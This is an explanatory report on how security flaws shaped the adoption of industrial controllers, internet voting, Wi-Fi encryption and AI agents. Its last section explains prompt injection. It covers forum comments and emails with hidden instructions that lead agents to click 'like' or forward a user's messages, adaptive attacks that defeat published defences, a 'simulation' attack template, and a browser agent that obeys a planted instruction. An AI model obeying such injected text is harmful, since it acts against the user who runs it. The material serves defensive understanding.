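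Much larger attacks followed in 2026. In April six US agencies warned of Iranian-linked attacks on controllers, including Rockwell's, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In late July coordinated attacks hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. CISA (2026) reported that some communities had to boil their water and that operators ran some plants by hand for long periods.

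CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The most common target was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran also shut down a small British power generator for four days that month, though the government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

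These attacks are the best evidence that the weakness lies in the design. Forescout (2026) found many known bugs in the Rockwell models that the attackers chose, but concluded that the attackers could have done all the reported damage without using any of them. A study by the security company Palo Alto Networks reached a similar conclusion about CyberAv3ngers in November. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises it. The group rented servers and installed the manufacturers' own engineering software on them, so its traffic looked like an engineer's normal session. It could also falsify the values on operators' screens, as Stuxnet had done, and it got in only because the controllers were reachable from the internet. (By early August nobody had confirmed a link between Iran and the July attacks on water utilities.)

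The damage was modest because the plants could run without their computers. In Braham, Minnesota, staff disconnected the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents never lost water because the town's tower normally holds enough for two days. Plymouth disconnected the controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran them manually. A full tower and manual operation both lower the loss L in the decision rule without a security update.

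Nearly twelve years passed between Project Basecamp and the Aliquippa attack. The delay probably has to do with money. A criminal earns nothing by flooding a pumping station but can make money by putting ransomware on a company's computers. Ransomware was involved in 38 per cent of the incidents in Christopher's survey. Most of the attackers who did target controllers worked for governments or sympathised with them, so the delay ended because of political conflict more than any technical discovery.

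### Whether plants connected more slowly

Plants have connected many of their systems despite the flaw. SANS's *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that data flows between plant and office networks have grown in quantity and sophistication since before Stuxnet. *Survey Identifies Gaps in Securing OT Access* reports that companies now connect systems they once isolated for security, and that more outside contractors log in remotely. In Christopher's survey, 45 per cent had installed or expanded a secure remote access system in the past year, and half of all incidents involved unauthorised access from outside.

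Cloud use has spread too. Only 17 per cent of Christopher's respondents reported none, but that question covered office networks as well as plants. Security Magazine's report on an earlier survey described a notable increase in cloud technology in control systems and gave a figure of 40 per cent, which is probably closer to the level inside plants.

Internet scans give a more mixed picture of how many industrial devices are accessible online. Kopriva saw signs of a decline in 2021 but a clear rise by 2024 (*It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, 2024). The *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) from Censys, which scans the whole internet, shows a slower rise since then. Counts for particular manufacturers have fallen, according to Forescout and Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2*.

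| Devices reachable from the internet | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All industrial devices | May 2021 to April 2024 | up about 30,000, from between 74,200 and 80,800 |
| All control system hosts | 2024 to early 2026 | up 4%, to about 134,000 |
| Rockwell controllers | March 2020 to June 2026 | down 47%, to 4,169 |
| Unitronics controllers | June 2025 to March 2026 | down 2.8% |

The two rows for all devices come from different counts and do not form one series. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, calls the 2025 totals flat. All these counts depend heavily on what the scanner treats as an industrial device. Within days of the Minnesota attacks, Censys and Forescout reported similar counts of exposed Rockwell equipment, 4,148 and 4,407. But Comparitech found only 179 suspected control devices responding on Modbus's usual port, and the title of Cheek (2026), *427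 or 4 Devices?*, suggests how far apart counts for Britain can be. The trend within one company's scans is more reliable than any single total.

A year and a half after the Aliquippa attack made Unitronics controllers notorious, owners were still taking hardly any of them offline. Rockwell's warnings to its customers in 2018, 2024 and 2026 may have had more effect, though the number of its devices online could also have fallen because owners retired old ones.

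None of this shows how quickly plants would have connected if controllers had checked who was sending commands, because other things also slowed them down. Owners keep controllers for decades, so new features arrive slowly whether or not they are safe. Engineers in a nuclear or chemical plant have to show that any change to a control system is safe before they make it, and perfect authentication would not remove that requirement. The expense of gateways and one-way links also discouraged connection, although a cellular modem is often cheaper than sending a technician to a remote pump.

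Old equipment and tight budgets seem to have held back the safeguards for remote access more than remote access itself. Christopher asked organisations that already had remote access what had stopped them from fully securing it. Sixty per cent named a lack of staff, time or money, and 46 per cent named old systems that did not work with the new controls.

The effect of security alone is easiest to see where a regulator acted. A nuclear operator that buys one-way links and gives up remote repairs is responding to the danger of cyberattack, since the links have little other use. Water utilities have similar controllers but a much weaker regulator. EPA tried to tighten their security requirements in 2023 but withdrew the order after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). Two Democratic senators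 introduced a bill for mandatory standards two weeks after the July attacks began, according to Willson's *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (2026). Regulation cannot explain the whole difference, because nuclear plants also have far more money and more to lose than a small town's water department.

Europe's share of the world's exposed control systems fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026. By Censys' totals, the number in Europe fell from about 47,000 to 43,000, while the number elsewhere rose by about 11 per cent. Censys mentions the European Union's newer security rules as a possible cause but says its data cannot establish one. France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of the decline in Europe's share, so local factors may be involved.

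### How convenience wears isolation away

Under the decision rule, a power station should tolerate only a tiny chance of attack. A water department that has never been attacked will tend to estimate its own risk as close to zero, and weigh that against the daily benefit of a modem that saves somebody a drive to the pump house. Each connection seems sensible at the time, and nobody adds up the risk of all of them.

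Sometimes the operator does not know the connection exists. CISA warned that contractors and equipment suppliers had installed cellular modems that did not appear in any records and that routine security scans missed. In Christopher's survey, 31 per cent had no formal central list of the remote access points into their control systems. The FBI and EPA added that one contractor may set up many utilities the same way, so an attacker who has worked out one network can get into the others.

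Outsiders who spot an exposed controller often cannot warn its owner. Censys found that about 70 per cent of exposed control systems were on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name only the phone company, which has no authority over the controller.

This makes isolation harder to sustain than the measures that protected Office and browsers. Microsoft changed the macro default once, and the change reached most users through updates. Isolation has to be maintained by every operator at every site, and a single modem can undo it. Replacing the equipment would help but is slow. Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100, one of the models the July attackers singled out, in April 2022 and will issue no more patches for it. Forescout still found 349 of them on the open internet in August 2026.

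## Internet voting and early Wi-Fi: rollouts that were stopped or delayed

Email, Office, browser plug-ins and industrial controllers were all in wide use before their flaws became a serious problem. A list of famous products has a selection bias. It leaves out those that insecurity kept from becoming famous, so it makes insecurity look like less of an obstacle than it is. If twenty products launch with an unfixed flaw and ten fail because of it, someone who studies only the other ten will conclude that such flaws never stop a product.

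Internet voting and early Wi-Fi reduce the bias because some organisations rejected them or delayed adopting them. Some bias remains because both cases are well known from striking attacks that researchers published, while a product that its maker quietly dropped at the design stage leaves little to study. The two cases can show that a flaw sometimes stops or slows a technology, but not how often this happens.

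### A secret ballot on an unknown device

Online banking works tolerably well even on computers that may be infected, because a customer who spots a wrong payment can report it and often get the money back. Elections have no such remedy, because officials must not know how anyone voted, and voters must not be able to prove how they voted, or they could sell their votes. If malicious software shows a voter the candidate she chose but sends a vote for another, neither she nor the officials will notice.

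The best answer researchers have is *end-to-end verifiability*. National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a two-year study by the US science academies, describes a typical version:

1. The system encrypts the vote and gives the voter a receipt that does not reveal her choice.
2. She can either cast this ballot or cancel it. If she cancels it, she can check that the system encrypted her choice correctly, and then she votes again.
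3. After the polls close, officials publish all the receipts, and she can look for hers.
4. Anyone can check the calculation that turns the encrypted votes into a result.

The system cannot predict which ballots voters will cancel, so it cannot cheat often without somebody catching it. The study concluded that this method is necessary for secure internet voting but not sufficient.

Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement that 21 computer scientists signed in January 2026, describes three unsolved problems with having voters check their votes. Malware can infect the checking app too, few voters check, and a voter who catches the system cheating cannot prove it to anyone.

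The lack of proof seems to me the hardest of these problems to solve. Suppose one voter in ten checks their vote, and malware that cannot predict who will check alters 50 votes. The chance that nobody notices is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. But officials would have about five complaints that they could not tell from false ones, so they could not cancel the election over them.

### The Pentagon's cancelled project

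Americans serving or living abroad have long had trouble getting ballots home by post in time. In 2000 the Pentagon ran a small internet voting pilot. The Center for Public Integrity found that it cost $6.2 million and delivered 84 votes, or about $74,000 a vote. Congress still ordered a larger trial, the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), which was to handle up to 100,000 real votes from 50 counties in seven states in 2004. SERVE cost $22 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped*.

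The Pentagon asked ten outside experts to review the security of the system. In January 2004 four of them, David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*. They warned that viruses on voters' computers, fake websites or floods of traffic could change or block votes, perhaps on a scale large enough to reverse a presidential election. They said no redesign of SERVE could remove these weaknesses, because they came from the internet and the personal computer. They also looked for a version that traded some convenience for more safety, but found the same fundamental problems in every internet-based variant.

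They also argued that a smooth trial would encourage wider use without revealing much about p, the chance of a successful attack. If nobody detected an attack in 2004, most people would take this as strong evidence that the system was safe. But a clever attack could leave no trace, and a larger system in later years would be a more tempting target.

On 30 January, ten days after the report's date, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE's use in the election. The official reason was the department's "inability to ensure the legitimacy of the votes" (Garamone, 2004, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*).

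Not everyone involved agreed with the critique. Route Fifty's *Some security analysts cast a 'no' vote on Defense's online absentee voting* (2004) calls it a minority report and notes that the review group included people the organisers knew to be highly critical of internet voting. The Department of Defense's own account of the project, *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, says that where state law allowed it, voters could have cancelled an online ballot by some other route and voted again, which would have made a bought vote worth less. The project team had also considered adding fictitious voters whose choices they knew in advance, so that tampering would show up as a mismatch. The account also notes that some overseas voters already returned their ballots by unencrypted fax, which is a fair objection because SERVE had to compete with the methods people were using.

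According to the same account, Wolfowitz acted because the critics' publicity could undermine public confidence. Jefferson and his co-authors write that the project's staff had known about the security problems all along. That knowledge had not stopped SERVE, but a public report did because it made the problems matter to someone senior enough to cancel the project.

Congress initially kept the requirement for a trial but let the Pentagon wait for technical standards. FVAP (2015), a review by the Pentagon's voting assistance office, records that Congress dropped the requirement through the defence act for the 2015 fiscal year, and that the department then stopped work on the idea.

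Some other American organizations and states still allowed internet voting. Carlson (2004), in *E-Voting Enthusiasts Face Hurdles*, reported that the Michigan Democratic Party allowed it that year despite the end of SERVE. By 2010, 19 states used some form of internet voting. Some states accept marked ballots as email attachments, although the National Academies consider email more vulnerable than many other ways of voting online.

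### Two days in Washington, DC

In 2010 the District of Columbia built an internet voting site for its overseas voters and, unusually, invited the public to attack it in a mock election before the real one. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues at the University of Michigan took almost complete control of the server within 48 hours (*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, 2012).

The team broke in by submitting a ballot whose file name contained a command. The server inserted the name into the command it used to encrypt the ballot, and so ran the team's command as well. The team then replaced every ballot with a forgery and arranged for the server to replace later ones too. They used unencrypted copies that the software had failed to delete to work out how nearly everyone had voted, and they found a 937-page file with the login details of the real voters for the coming election.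 Officials took almost two working days to notice the attack, even though the team had made the "Thank You" page play their university's fight song.

The District gave up online return for the November election. Voters could still download a blank ballot, but they had to post it back.

A patch would have fixed the file-name bug, so the test is not direct evidence about the harder problem of securing the voter's own device. It shows that a small programming error can expose every vote at once, and that officials may not notice. Something similar happened in a real election in the Australian state of New South Wales in 2015, when researchers found a weakness in the online voting system after voting had begun. The last seat was decided by 3,177 votes, far fewer than the number cast online before officials patched the weakness. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited it.

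In 2018, the National Academies recommended against internet voting until "very robust guarantees" of secrecy, security and verifiability exist, but did not object to sending blank ballots online. They also rejected storing votes on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can later alter, because malware on the voter's device can change the vote before it is recorded.

### Estonia goes ahead

Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005 and was the first country to offer it to all voters in binding national elections. Fewer than 2 per cent of voters used it in 2005, and 51.2 per cent did in the 2023 parliamentary election, according to ID.ee, the website of the country's digital identity system. In the October 2025 local elections, 270,818 of the 594,117 votes (45.6 per cent) were cast online, according to the official count at Valimised.ee. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung gives 45.8 per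 cent, down from 46.9 per cent in the 2021 local elections, so growth seems to have levelled off.

Estonia does not claim to have made voters' computers safe. It has several ways of limiting the damage:

- Every citizen has a digital identity card, so the system knows who is voting.
- A voter can vote online several times, and only the last vote counts. A paper vote overrides any online vote. NDI's *Internet Voting in Estonia* (2013) presents these rules as a protection for secrecy, because someone who watches or pays a voter cannot be sure that the vote will stand.
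- For 15 minutes after voting, the voter can use a separate app to check that the ballot arrived and shows the right choice.

*I-voting*, published by the state's information system authority (RIA), reports that nearly 10 per cent of online voters used the checking app in the 2024 European election, a record. It also reports that nobody detected any attack on the election systems. Jefferson and his co-authors' warning about undetected attacks applies here too, although twenty years of elections exposed to a hostile Russia are better evidence than one trial would have been.

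*Internet voting in Estonia 2005–2019*, a study of eleven elections, attributes the rapid growth of internet voting there to a state and society that were already highly digital. One of the signatories of the Princeton statement gave a similar explanation when a reader asked about Estonia. He added that the system depends on an honest government and remains open to attacks on voters' own computers. In 2017 Estonia suspended the use of its ID cards after the discovery of a flaw that affected more than 750,000 of them. In 2023, more than half of all voters voted online.

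Estonia still allows voting by computer but has been more cautious about phones. Parliament legalized phone voting in 2024, but in 2025 the National Electoral Committee narrowly voted to delay it, as Baltic News' *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025) reported. On 29 October 2026, the committee approved it for the 2027 parliamentary election. The Supreme Court overturned that decision within a month, according to Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia's 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026).

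The court objected that voters would have to get the app from Google's and Apple's stores, under terms that Estonian law does not govern. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the court also could not rule out that a store might alter the app, and it held that this possibility can damage trust in an election even if nothing happens. The site also reports that the court found phone voting would raise turnout only slightly, and that the committee had not shown this to outweigh the risks. In the decision rule, the benefit b was small, the loss L was very large, and nobody could estimate the probability p.

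The argument continues in the United States. In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, set up by the investor Bradley Tusk, released software called VoteSecure and said that secure mobile voting was within reach. The Princeton signatories replied that VoteSecure had the familiar weaknesses and a new one that lets an attacker steal votes. VoteSecure's developers accepted much of the criticism but disagreed about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. In February 2026 the Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University, opposed a Maryland bill to let voters return ballots online in municipal elections.

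### How researchers broke Wi-Fi's first encryption

Wi-Fi sends data by radio, so anyone nearby can pick it up. The 1997 standard included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was supposed to make a wireless link about as private as a cable, keep strangers off the network, and stop them from altering messages.

Everyone on a WEP network shared one secret key. For each packet, the sending device picked a 24-bit number and joined it to the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits. It combined this stream with the message and sent the number along unencrypted so that the receiver could generate the same stream. If M is the message and K the stream, an eavesdropper sees C = M ⊕ K, where ⊕ flips each bit of M if the matching bit of K is 1.

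This is safe only if no stream is ever used twice. When two packets share a number, they share K, and combining them cancels it:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and the same 24-bit number, an eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can read the other. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers. A busy network sending full-size packets at 11 megabits a second would use them all in about five hours. If devices chose the numbers at random, a repeat would be more likely than not after 5,000 packets.

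In *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described several flaws in WEP and concluded that it failed to achieve its security goals. In *Security of the WEP algorithm*, a notice about the same work, they said the attacks needed only cheap, ordinary equipment and told users not to rely on WEP.

The timeline in Kargl's *Wireless (In-)Security* (2001) starts with an October 2000 paper on WEP with "unsafe at any key size" in its title, and dates the Berkeley team's work to January 2001. In August 2001 Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir showed a more serious flaw, that some of the 24-bit numbers leaked parts of the secret key itself. Another team put the attack into practice that month, and free programs such as AirSnort soon let anyone within radio range recover a key by listening for long enough.

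A longer key did not help, and owners had no patch to install. But unlike the problem with voting, this flaw could be fixed by changing the design, since Wi-Fi with better encryption does everything that Wi-Fi with WEP did. The industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products announced a replacement, WPA, in October 2002, and the first certified products arrived in spring 2003. WPA changed the key for every packet and could run on much of the existing equipment. WPA2, with a stronger cipher, followed in 2004.

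### Whether companies waited

For about two years, companies that wanted Wi-Fi knew that its built-in protection did not work, and some organizations refused to use Wi-Fi at all. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, banned wireless networks in January 2002. That May the electronics chain Best Buy switched off its wireless cash registers after reports that people in the car park could pick up customers' data.

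Other companies worked around the problem by treating the wireless network as if it were the public internet and making staff connect through separately encrypted software, a mild form of the isolation that power plants use. This made Wi-Fi safer but more expensive and more awkward to use.

Home users had much less reason than companies to care that researchers had broken WEP. A neighbour who broke into a home network might use the connection or read some email, whereas an intruder on an office network could get at the whole company's files. The break also made no difference to the many home users who had not turned WEP on, because the equipment usually came with encryption off. When hobbyists drove around logging some 228,000 wireless networks in June 2004, they found encryption on only about 38 per cent. The count does not separate homes from offices, and some of the open networks may have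 had other protection.

Not all firms were careful. In 2005 criminals broke into the network of the American retailer TJX through poorly protected Wi-Fi at its Marshalls stores, and went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards. WPA had been available for two years by then. The attack came about four years after the free cracking programs appeared, a long delay for a flaw that a hobbyist could exploit.

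It is harder to say how much WEP's flaws slowed Wi-Fi adoption among companies overall. These examples have a selection bias, because bans and switch-offs were more likely to make the news than uneventful installations. It is also unclear whether the new standards released pent-up demand. Intel launched Centrino, its laptop package with built-in Wi-Fi, in March 2003, only weeks before the first WPA products appeared, so either could explain a rise in company use after that spring.

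### Other explanations

Companies would probably have adopted Wi-Fi more slowly than homes even if WEP had been secure, because offices already had faster wired networks and most homes had none. Technology budgets also shrank after the dot-com crash. If security concerns caused the delay, the most sensitive firms should have held back until WPA arrived in 2003 and then caught up. That explanation would be weaker if firms with little to protect waited as long as banks and laboratories, or if company purchases followed sales of new laptops instead. The refusals at Livermore and Best Buy were plainly about security. I think WEP's flaws probably delayed ordinary offices too, but this is not established.

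Security is more likely to have been the cause in voting, because the timing is so close. Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE ten days after the report, and Washington dropped online return straight after the mock election. But SERVE also had other problems. The Pentagon had invited 55 states and territories and ended up with seven states, while the others cited reasons such as staff shortages, tight budgets and the need for new laws. Only about 400 people had asked to be told when the system would open, although the main publicity campaign had not begun. SERVE might have disappointed its sponsors even if it had been secure. In Estonia's neighbour Latvia, Jēkabsons (2026) argues in *E-vēlēšanas Latvijā ir iespējamas. Bet ne tagad* that online voting is legally and technically possible in principle but cannot happen now, and that the main obstacle is neither the constitution nor security.

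Security would be a less convincing explanation for the limited use of internet voting if places without any security objection had also not adopted it, or if a convincing technical solution appeared and nobody adopted it. The flaw alone does not prevent adoption, since Estonia uses internet voting even though its voters' computers have the same weakness as American ones.

The two technologies also differed in who could stop them. One official could stop SERVE with a memo, and a single court ruling kept phone voting out of Estonia's next election. Nobody had that power over Wi-Fi, so each company decided for itself and households kept using it. An election authority has reason to be strict, because a voter who accepts the risk of an infected phone also imposes it on everyone who votes on paper. A stolen election can't be refunded the way a bank refunds fraud, and paper ballots already work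 for most voters. Companies could wait two years for better Wi-Fi encryption and lose little, while election officials have now waited more than twenty for a safe way to vote from home.

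## Prompt injection: how it works and why it has no complete fix

Internet voting stalled partly because nobody could be sure that a voter's computer would send the vote she chose. An *open-web agent*, an AI agent that works on public web pages, raises a similar doubt because a prompt injection can make it follow an attacker's text as if the user had written it.

### A request to summarise a page

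Suppose a woman is logged in to a gardening forum and asks her browser's agent to summarise a long discussion about sheds. One comment has nothing to do with sheds. Its writer has addressed it to AI assistants and asks them to "like" his post. The agent may then go through these steps:

1. The software around the AI model puts her request into a text for the model to read.
2. It adds the contents of the page to the same text, including the odd comment.
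3. The model produces whatever seems to come next. This should be a summary, but it may be a command to click "like".
4. The software carries out the command in her browser, and the forum records a like from her account.
5. The model goes on to write the summary.

The agent's click looks the same to the forum as hers, because both come from a browser in which she has logged in. A stray like does no harm, but the same steps work when the comment contains a more harmful instruction and the agent can reach her email or her bank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's AI models, describes an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The agent reads the email when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can send the same email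 to a thousand inboxes.

The victim may never find out. Most people read only an agent's final answer, and an attack can leave no trace there, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Many products log the agent's steps, but the logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

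A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it has received so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C writes that nothing inside a model distinguishes data from instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". He argues that this makes the weakness to prompt injection part of the technology.

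He wrote the article because many security specialists assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which they know how to prevent. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a box into an SQL command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL where the site expects a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there. The Michigan team that took over Washington's internet voting site used a closely related attack, hiding a command in a file name.

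Websites can prevent SQL injection with *parameterised queries*. The site sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. This works because a database handles commands and stored values differently. A language model has no such difference to enforce. A developer can add a note telling the model that the next part is only data, but the note is also text, and an attacker can write similar notes. Some of the most successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected imitated the model's own reasoning or faked messages from the user.

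David C prefers to describe the model as a *confused deputy*, the security term for a program tricked into misusing its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

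Specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and the attack is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks as companies build AI into most of their software. This wave may be worse, because website owners could adopt a complete fix for SQL injection, while users of language models have no such fix for prompt injection.

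Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached much the same conclusion. Its post about its web browser, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), says that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares the problem to scams that target people. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, since companies let employees read strangers' emails every day even though some fall for fraud. Because no defense is guaranteed to work, the useful measure is how often attacks succeed.

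### Defences that failed against a determined attacker

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing boundary by marking outside text as data, training models to ignore instructions inside it, and scanning it for attacks. Most tests of these defences measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that make the system do what the attacker wanted.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection or *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

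The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or attack software with little computing power behind it. Nasr and colleagues changed their attacks to suit each defence. Their software tried an attack, scored the result, altered the wording and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest.

The prompt sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the request stays prominent. Fixed attacks beat it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive software beat it more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the request didn't help. Spotlighting, which marks off the text that the model should trust, did equally badly.

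The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Many criminals would give up sooner, but one skilled attacker can find a method that others can copy.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

In late 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger test of the models themselves with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues set contestants 41 scenarios. In each one, the contestant controlled a single piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a page. To win, the contestant usually had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer.

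The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, which could easily be due to chance, and concluded that the way a company trains its models matters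 more.

The contest was easier than a real attack in that contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal usually has to guess both. The researchers therefore treat the measured success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the agent gets only one turn.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds through August 2026 and a public competition, with large prizes, to attack agents as companies deploy them.

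### What the companies report

Gray Swan also turned the best attacks from its contests into a fixed test. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios, as the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
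| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 per cent for a single strong attack on that model and 33.6 per cent for ten. The attacks came from an earlier Gray Swan test, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

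Fixed lists of attacks have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues described, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can give a false sense of security. Results also depend heavily on the list. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent on a smaller list, according to The Decoder, and 4.8 per cent on the one in the table, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were against agents that operate a computer through its screen, much as an open-web agent does. The rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent for these agents and 0.3 per cent for coding agents.

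Extra software around the model helps defend against prompt injection. In an earlier test of Claude's browser extension, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each scenario, and improved safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, according to Anthropic. Later, with Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. But the September card reports that browser attacks developed by testers against an older model, Opus 4.7, still worked on newer ones when the additional safeguards were off.

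OpenAI's tests show that an agent is much harder to protect than a chatbot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks made directly in the chat. When the instructions were in content that an agent was processing, the average was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. Two sister models had rates of 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies used different attacks.

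Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed winning attacks from the contest, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### How a low rate adds up

An agent that reads the web all day may meet many attacks. If each attack works with probability a, and the agent meets n of them, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

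The formula assumes that attacks are independent, which is not quite true. For Opus 4.5 it predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because almost no attack worked in some scenarios. The formula overstates what an attacker gains from repeated attempts on one target. It is more accurate at low success rates, giving 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 after ten attempts, against a measured 0.7.

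The table applies the formula to agents that face different numbers of attacks in a year. The two success rates are round numbers close to those Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

| Attacks met in a year | If 0.1% work | If 3% work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 365 | 31% | nearly 100% |

An agent that blocks 999 of every 1,000 attacks but faces one a day is as likely to be compromised over a year as an agent that blocks 97 of every 100 and faces one a month. The yearly chance p in the decision rule therefore depends as much on the number of attacks as on the quality of the model. The firm in the earlier example could tolerate a p of 0.6 per cent for each seat. It would reach that limit at six attacks a year with the better agent, and a single attack would exceed it with the weaker one. The home user, who could tolerate 60 per cent, would reach the limit at about 900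 attacks a year with the better agent and about 30 with the weaker one.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who reaches many targets. If the same text reaches a million agents and works 0.1 per cent of the time, it compromises about a thousand of them. Herley estimated that only 0.37 per cent of users fell for phishing in a year, and criminals still made a business of it.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

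A hijacked agent can do more damage in a browser than in most other software because it can carry information from one website to another. The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it was never designed to stop users from copying information between sites, and an agent acts in the user's place.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested this on seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They made test websites in which one page contained a frame showing a page from another site, as many pages do with advertisements. Then they asked each agent to summarise the page, type into it or follow an instruction written on it. The results fell into three groups:

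- ChatGPT Atlas, in the mode that lets its agent act, read the framed page and obeyed the planted instruction. The researchers used it to copy data from one site to another.
- Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also read the framed page and could type into pages, but they refused the planted instruction.
- Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox kept framed pages away from their agents, which also could not type into pages.

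Four browsers therefore met the conditions for an attack, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed one only on Atlas. The other three relied on the model to refuse the injected instruction. The researchers tried only a simple instruction, and a more skilful one might have worked. They concluded that in these browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

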